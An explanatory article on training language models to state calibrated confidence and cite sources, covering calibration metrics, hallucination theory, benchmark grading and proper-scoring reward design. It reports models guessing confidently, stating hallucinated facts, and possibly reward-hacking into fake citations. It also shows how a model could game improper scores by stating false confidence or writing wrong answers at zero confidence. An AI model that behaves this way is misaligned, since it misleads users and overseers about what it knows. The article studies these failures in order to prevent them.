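# Training AI systems to cite sources and state calibrated confidence

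## What it means to train for epistemic standards

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use them to look up facts, summarise research and get advice, often with no easy way to check the answers. Much of what people learn from doctors, journalists and reference books is also hard to check. People expect these informants to rely on good sources, make clear what supports a claim, and sound no surer than the evidence allows. These expectations are epistemic standards, or rules for making assertions well.

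Training for epistemic standards means teaching a model to cite sources and state calibrated confidence by changing either the text it learns from or the score it learns to raise. Developers can also leave training unchanged and check the model's answers afterwards. The argument for changing training is that ordinary training never directly targets either behavior.

### How developers build a language model

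Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model through a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each point the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, style and a great deal of factual knowledge.

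Training a model to predict human text also yields popular falsehoods, because a sentence that people often write is a good prediction whether or not it is true. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give examples from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. It also said that humans typically use 10% of their brains. A larger model trained the same way would predict human text better, so Evans and colleagues expected that scale alone would not fix this kind of error, though they called the argument speculative. They also point out that people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know, so a model that imitates them learns nothing about the gaps in its own knowledge.

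Pretraining leaves some usable signal about how likely a model is to be right. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3's confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.81 across a range of standardised tests. But confidence computed from a model's internal probabilities differs from the confidence it expresses when asked, which is just more generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

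Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it is meant to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the model keeps learning by prediction, but on a smaller set of chosen examples of good answers. The mismatch over "I don't know" can return here. Someone who writes a confident example answer presumably knows the subject, but a model that imitates the answer may learn the confident manner without the knowledge.

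The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. In one common version, human raters compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and that prediction serves as the reward. Evans and colleagues observe that raters can judge whether a statement is witty or appealing much more easily than whether it is true. DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training favours answers that sound fluent and confident. The paper is conceptual and presents no new measurements, so its claim about how raters behave needs empirical support.

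In another version, an automatic checker compares each answer with a known solution and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This removes the charm problem but leaves another. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* that under such grading, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that makes up a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never scores lower than declining, and sometimes scores higher.

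### Four properties that come apart

People discussing "truthful" or "reliable" AI tend to conflate four things. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Attribution means naming a source that supports the claim. Judgement about sources means giving each source as much weight as it deserves, which matters even when the answer cites nothing.

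A model can become more accurate and also more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. On a factual recall test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.2% accuracy, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and the highest the firm had measured at the time. But on the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 attempted an answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two changes cancelled out in the overall score. In later results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that were not correct in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. It reflects how much a model guesses,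 not its calibration error, because the models were not asked how confident they were.

Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,000 questions at or beyond the limits of what a model could know: invented people and places, events after the training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28% of them, nearly the lowest figure in the group, yet its calibration on the answers it did give was second best. Gemma 4 31B declined or hedged on 57% and had the worst calibration. Even for GPT-5.4-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, though the test was harsh because half the questions had no right answer available.

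Attributing a claim correctly is different from judging whether its source is reliable. Suppose a model says that breaking a mirror brings bad luck and links to a web page on superstitions that asserts this. The attribution is correct, but it gives the reader no good reason to believe the claim. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, observes that current tests mostly check whether a claim traces back to the retrieved text and whether the citation is correct. It calls for tests of a harder skill, assessing the reliability of evidence and of the other AI systems that supply it. A model can also give sound answers without attribution. If it learned chemistry from good textbooks, its answers may be right, but without citations the reader has to take them on trust.

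### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts *n* answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

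Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*. If a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Now suppose a model gets the same 120 out of 200 answers right but states 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers to trust. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that a model can look well calibrated simply by reporting its average accuracy on every answer.

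The missing property is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one. Ties count as half, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

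Both models above score 0.5 because neither is more likely to be right when it is more confident. The table adds two more imaginary models, C and D, with the same overall accuracy.

| Model | Stated confidence and results | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 100 questions (60 right), 60% on 100 (60 right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% on all 200 (120 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
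| C | 90% on 100 (90 right), 60% on 100 (30 right) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| D | 90% on 100 (90 right), 30% on 100 (30 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |

Models A and C have the same calibration error, but C is far more useful. For C, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time and ties with it about 31% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Model D differs from C only in that its confidence is 30% where C's is 60%, which removes all of the calibration error without changing the AUROC. A developer can make the same correction without changing the model itself, by using held-out data to rescale its confidence, but this kind of rescaling can't make model B's confidence informative.

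The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is either 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both qualities, and it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability.

The problem with model B also occurs in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence stated by Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, with a confidence signal from its internal probabilities. On clean images, the two looked identical on a plot of confidence against accuracy. But on the same predictions, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal. The stated confidence was high and hardly varied, so it looked well calibrated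 because the model was nearly always right. If lower calibration error is the only result reported for a training method, the model may therefore have learned only its average accuracy.

### Where a standard can enter training

The idea of training for these properties predates ChatGPT. *Truthful AI*, from a group based mostly at Oxford, was mainly concerned with AI systems that choose statements for their effect, such as making a sale, with no regard for truth. Evans and colleagues described a "broadly truthful" system as one that, among other things, avoids misleading people with true statements, is well calibrated, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They considered this standard too vague to enforce, so they proposed the narrower requirement that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably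 likely to be false.

Evans and colleagues preferred a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty, under which a system asserts only what it believes. An outsider can check a statement against the facts but has no agreed way to determine what an AI system believes. Also, if training rewards both honesty and stating a convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that truthfulness has a loophole too, because a system can avoid saying anything false by saying nothing. Any workable training target must therefore also reward useful answers.

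The same paper sketched most of the methods that researchers have since tried. There are four places where a standard can enter:

- Which text the developers keep. They can give more weight to textbooks and academic papers in pretraining and drop less reliable material.
- How they label it. A document can carry a note on its origin or its truthfulness, so that the model has a chance to learn the difference between kinds of source instead of never meeting the bad ones.
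- Which examples the model imitates. Fine-tuning can use a small set of answers that show the wanted behaviour, including well-placed doubt.
- What the developers reward. Raters can check claims against clear criteria instead of going by impression, or the reward can include a term for calibration or for supported citations.

The first two act mainly on pretraining and the others on post-training, and a developer can combine them. Each has an obvious weakness. Evans and colleagues expected filtering to get harder as AI-written text becomes more common on the web, and they noted that a rater may mark a complex false statement as true.

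Four years later, the emphasis had moved from falsehoods towards a wider set of virtues. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposed "epistemic virtue evals", an open set of tests with public rankings of the major systems, though it offered only a design and not a finished benchmark. One test would use proper scoring rules to measure calibration across many subjects. Another would penalise hedging that hides what the model is committed to. To detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), "flip tests" would reverse the user's apparent opinion in an otherwise identical question and check whether the answer changed. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to the model and check each against sources. Forethought proposed these tests partly because developers can train for what they can measure, and suggested varying the methods occasionally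 to keep developers from training to the test.

### Is calibration the right thing to want?

DeVilling thinks the measurement is fundamentally mistaken, because calibration is a statistical relation between probabilities and outcomes, whereas humility is a way of speaking. In his example, a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it states every answer as "The answer is X", without qualification, so a reader who trusts it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient it is definite fails the patient in the same way, even if such diagnoses turn out to be right 60% of the time.

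There is evidence for the gap he describes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal confidence in four models. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for internal confidence. This comparison somewhat favours internal confidence, because its figures had already been recalibrated. The AUROCs don't have this problem, and they were also higher for internal confidence (0.63 to 0.75) than for stated confidence (0.53 to 0.60), which suggests that some of the information about likely errors does not reach the reader.

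But this is an objection to scoring hidden probabilities, and an evaluator can score what the model says instead. DeVilling's own description of a humble model has it answer directly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and start with its doubt below 60%. This is a calibration scheme that uses phrases instead of numbers. An evaluator can check it by counting how many of the answers that came with "I'm not certain" were right.

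Şenol and colleagues, who cite DeVilling's diagnosis with approval, built a test along these lines that needs no access to a model's internals. It classifies each response as declined, hedged, definite and right, or definite and wrong, and separately compares stated confidence with correctness. When the researchers restored the blacked-out text to the documents, the models answered almost perfectly, so an inability to read the documents doesn't explain which models held back. Checked against human coders on a sample of 560 responses, the automatic classifier exaggerated the differences between models. The researchers also told models to report zero confidence when they declined to answer, but depending on the model, only 7% to 80% of refusals came with a zero. Some of the other refusals seem to have reported confidence in the decision to decline, so Şenol and colleagues compute calibration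 only on answers that make a definite claim.

The results also give DeVilling some support. Across the 14 models, restraint and calibration did not reliably rise and fall together, so anyone who wants both should measure each separately. With so few models, though, the study could have missed a real link.

The part of the objection that is hardest to answer concerns evidence more than tone. A model could make guesses that are right 70% of the time, accurately report 70% confidence in them, and still have no grounds to offer for any particular claim. DeVilling proposes measuring the ratio between how confidently a model asserts something and how much evidence supports it, which should stay near 1. He concedes that there is no good way to measure the evidence yet. The model's fit to its training text doesn't amount to justification, overlap with retrieved documents is only as reliable as the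 documents, and counting citations may just reward longer answers.

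## Theory: why clean training text does not prevent confident errors

Removing falsehoods from a model's training text would help with popular myths like the one about the smashed mirror, but models also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

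A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated as fact. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if every sentence in the corpus were true. They also argue that the usual way of grading models then gives developers little reason to train these hallucinations away. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work that *Nature* published, added an experiment on four frontier models.

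### What pretraining optimises

Write *p* for the distribution of real text that the corpus samples, and $\hat p(x)$ for the probability that the model would write the text *x*. Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(x)\bigr]$$

This is the average surprisal of real text under the model. A text counts as 0.7 in the average if the model gave it a probability of one half, and as 13.8 if the model gave it one in a million. Because near-zero probabilities raise the average so much, the model has to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly come up.

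Minimising this loss tends to make the model calibrated over texts. Let *T* be the set of texts that the model rates above some cut-off. Suppose that 50% of real text falls in *T* but only 40% of what the model writes does. The optimiser can then lower the loss by multiplying the probability of everything in *T* by a factor *s* slightly above 1 and shrinking all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. The multiplication lowers the loss by $p(T)\log s$, and the shrinking raises it by $\log(1-\hat p(T)+s\,\hat p(T))$. At *s* = 1 the slope of the loss is therefore $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, and its size is the calibration gap:

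$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the gap is zero too. This only requires the model to be flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, which a large network presumably is.

This kind of calibration is a weak property because it concerns a single cut-off, and even a model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would have it. It is also quite different from the calibration of claims. If the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, a model that is calibrated over texts gives each of the 365 dates about the same probability, picks one, and states it as plainly as it would state Einstein's. Its probabilities are sound, but the sentence is false 364 times out of 365. The model could write "I don't know" instead, but pretraining teaches it to do so only about as often as people do.

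### Judging an answer and writing one

To show how many errors follow, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task. Imagine a test in which half the items are real texts, all of them true by assumption, and the other half are random picks from the set *E* of plausible errors. For each item the question is "Is this output valid?" Any language model can take this test if it answers "yes" whenever $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem relates its mistakes on the test to its mistakes in writing:

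$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items that the model misjudges. *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* is the set of erroneous ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term is the calibration gap at the cut-off $1/|E|$.

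The proof has two cases, one for each way the model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it gave that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects true texts, some share of real text lies below the cut-off, and calibration means that about the same share of the model's own output lies there too. Valid texts can make up very little of that output, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. The proof does not depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time.

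Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions. In the birthday example, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or 0.0055. Suppose the source always gives a date, but the corpus happens to omit certain people. For these people, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. Used as a judge, the model therefore rejects every date, including the true ones, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.0055, or 0.9945. The actual rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.

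### Facts that appear once

A developer can't list the facts missing from a corpus, but can estimate how many there are. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of samples seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next sample will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people not yet covered. About the same share of a calibrated model's own birthday statements are about such people, and nearly all of those dates are wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing. The model may have memorised them, so they need not be the ones it gets wrong.

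Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version of this bound in 2024, without questions or abstentions. The later version includes both, and holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus. *N* is the number of training examples, and $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The "20%" is a limit for very large corpora. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate, so calibration alone doesn't force many more errors.

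The bound assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that no other fact helps to predict them. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but spelling, grammar and arithmetic don't, because they follow rules a model can learn. Capital cities may be arbitrary, but they appear so often in training text that the singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative.

Published titles and their authors recur in CVs, on journal pages and in reference lists, so few of them should be one-offs, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right. The researchers reply that their theory gives only a lower bound on errors, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is fair, but it means the one-off argument explains little about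 fake citations.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple word-pair models on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from roughly 0 to 50%. This gentler slope is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose as well. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with the share of one-off facts fixed at about 28%. They deliberately worsened the calibration of the smallest model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training, and hallucination fell by about 40%, as the theory would suggest. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced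 it, by 8 to 10%, so worsening calibration does not reliably reduce hallucination. All of the study's models are tiny by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it for the journal that published it.

### What cleaning the corpus can and can't do

Cleaning the corpus can't lower either bound, because both already assume a corpus without errors. It only prevents the additional errors a model would make by copying falsehoods. An all-true corpus also lacks the wrong examples that a hallucination detector needs. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can't automatically identify hallucinations if it learns only from correct examples, but that detection becomes possible once experts supply labelled wrong ones.

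Adding examples of "I don't know" can lower the overall error rate without making the dates a model does give more accurate. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements are one-offs, and that the developers add 1,000 statements saying "I don't know her birthday", spread evenly over the people in the corpus. One-offs are now 10% of the examples, and the bound falls to about 10%. But a calibrated model now also declines about half the time, so about 20% of the dates it gives are still wrong. The additions would help more if they covered exactly the facts the model lacks, but the people who write the training text don't know which those are.

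A model can avoid errors without violating the theorem. Suppose it always writes "I don't know" for the people whose birthdays it never saw. It makes no errors, and because the source always gave a date for these people, δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is negative. Kalai and Vempala's title is therefore easy to misread, since a model can be badly calibrated over texts, as this one is, without asserting anything false. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining.

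Post-training optimises something other than cross-entropy, so nothing in it keeps δ small. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning are consistent with this. Retrieval is another way to avoid confident errors, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have learned it.

Using Kalai and Vempala's original framework, Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that any model, calibrated or not, will very probably hallucinate if it assigns probability to statements outside its training data. The framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it never saw. For arbitrary facts, a model without retrieval can do little to avoid hallucinating except repeat what it has seen or decline to answer.

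*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from limited memory. It drops the calibration assumption on the grounds that this assumption forces the model to assign probability to unseen facts.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

If post-training can teach a model to decline, something else must explain why models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading, which gives a guess with any chance of being right a higher expected score than "I don't know". This holds even for a model with web search when the search finds nothing.

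Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison didn't reflect a lack of knowledge.

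Most well-known tests reward guessing, as o4-mini tends to do, over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

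How benchmark scores affect a model is less clear. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with the scores in mind, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. The more direct route is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because it scores answers exactly as the benchmarks do. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this kind of training selects against declining to answer across all the questions it uses. It cites a result from Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

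Kalai and colleagues name two reasons a model may invent an answer: it can't retrieve the fact, or training rewarded it for never abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't separate these causes empirically. The distinction matters because a change in grading can address only the second. The 2026 paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can't retrieve the fact in either case, but what counts as an honest answer differs.

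### Putting a price on errors

The standard remedy, which dates back at least to 1970, is to penalise wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is above zero exactly when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The preprint mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2.) A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving credit of *t* for declining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

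Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. How much an error matters depends on the setting (a wrong acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift), and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given. They propose making this change to the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. Anthropic already reports one score with a penalty of 1, but doesn't tell the model about the penalty.

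This approach scores a model's decision to answer, not its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues think calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The case study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

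| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

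The safeguard lowers every model's score on plain accuracy, so a developer who tracks accuracy would drop it. When the scoring includes a penalty, the safeguard raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the scoring. Stating the penalty also helps without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

Abstaining is never right in the "no penalty" column with stated scoring, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the safeguard there with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains in that column are less impressive than they look, because a second attempt can be expected to help a little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them.

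The case study shows which systems a benchmark would favour, but not that developers would respond. Wei Xing, an assistant professor who criticised the work in The Conversation, thinks they mostly won't, because users want confident answers and checking whether a model is sure enough to answer takes extra computing. Xing argues that business incentives would therefore favour guessing even if the benchmarks changed. These incentives are a real obstacle, but they haven't stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5-mini, which declines to answer most SimpleQA questions, or Google from releasing Gemini 4 models, which rarely guess on the Artificial Analysis recall test. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when given one may not do so in ordinary use.

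### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The four frontier models in the case study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that abstention barely changed when they gave a range of models penalties from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, all ten models they report lost heavily at penalties of 10 and above. Every model did better when the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence instead of letting it decide whether to answer. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the stated confidence held useful information that the models weren't acting on, although every score was still below zero, which is the score for always declining.

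*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) suggests that models can abstain more often because of the answer format they are given, without responding to the confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point.

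Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems, and larger ones may well do better. Moon also trained one of them, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of the right decision at particular thresholds, but it still didn't follow new thresholds consistently.

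## Theory: reward rules that make honest confidence the best strategy

A penalty for wrong answers scores only the model's decision whether to answer at a given confidence threshold. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence with every answer and score that number. They then need a score that the model can't raise by misreporting its confidence or by giving a worse answer.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

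Let *q* be the confidence the model states, *p* its actual chance of being right, and *c* the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A scoring rule turns *q* and *c* into a number. A proper rule gives its best expected score when *q* = *p*, and a strictly proper rule does so only then.

The most obvious rule, a penalty equal to the absolute difference between *q* and *c*, isn't proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it states 100%, its average penalty falls to 0.30, so it does better by claiming certainty.

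Squaring the gap gives the Brier score and fixes the problem. The expected penalty becomes

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, and higher scores are better. The slope of the expected score is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses this score as a training reward and compares it to a betting game in which a confident answer is a large bet.

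Neither score rewards being right. The leftover Brier term, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero whether a model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that controls its own answers can therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by having the model answer first, then holding the answer fixed and training only the confidence. This protects accuracy, but the training isn't designed to improve it.

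### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train both at once. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the ordinary reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². For a model with a 70% chance of being right, this works out as follows.

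| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which equals *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². An honest report therefore earns *p*² on average, and any other report earns less. If the model is choosing between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance, the first can earn an average of 0.49 and the second at most 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

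Over many questions, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. Models B and D, two of the imaginary models introduced earlier, both have 60% accuracy. Model B always states 60% confidence and would earn 0.36, while model D separates its good answers from its bad ones and would earn 0.45. So a model that has learned only its average accuracy can still earn more by telling easy questions from hard ones.

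However, RLCR does not teach a model to decline to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, while "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the checker counts it as wrong, so the best strategy is to keep guessing and state low confidence. The reward also gives less weight to progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a correctness-only reward, both improvements add 0.10.

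### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here. Suppose a developer adds it to the correctness reward, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, earns ln 1, which is 0. The model therefore earns more on average by giving the wrong answer than by giving one with an even chance of being right.

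At low confidence, a logarithmic score plus a bonus of 1 for correctness rewards wrong answers more than right ones. A model that states 1% confidence gets a logarithmic score of −4.6 if its answer is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. The bonus raises the score for a right answer only to −3.6.

Damani and colleagues give a general condition. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer and *S*(*q*, *c*) the calibration penalty. As *p* rises, the expected reward of an honest model changes at the rate λ − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)]. (The last line of their proof drops λ and a sign, but the condition they state is correct.) Better answers therefore never lower the reward as long as

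$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

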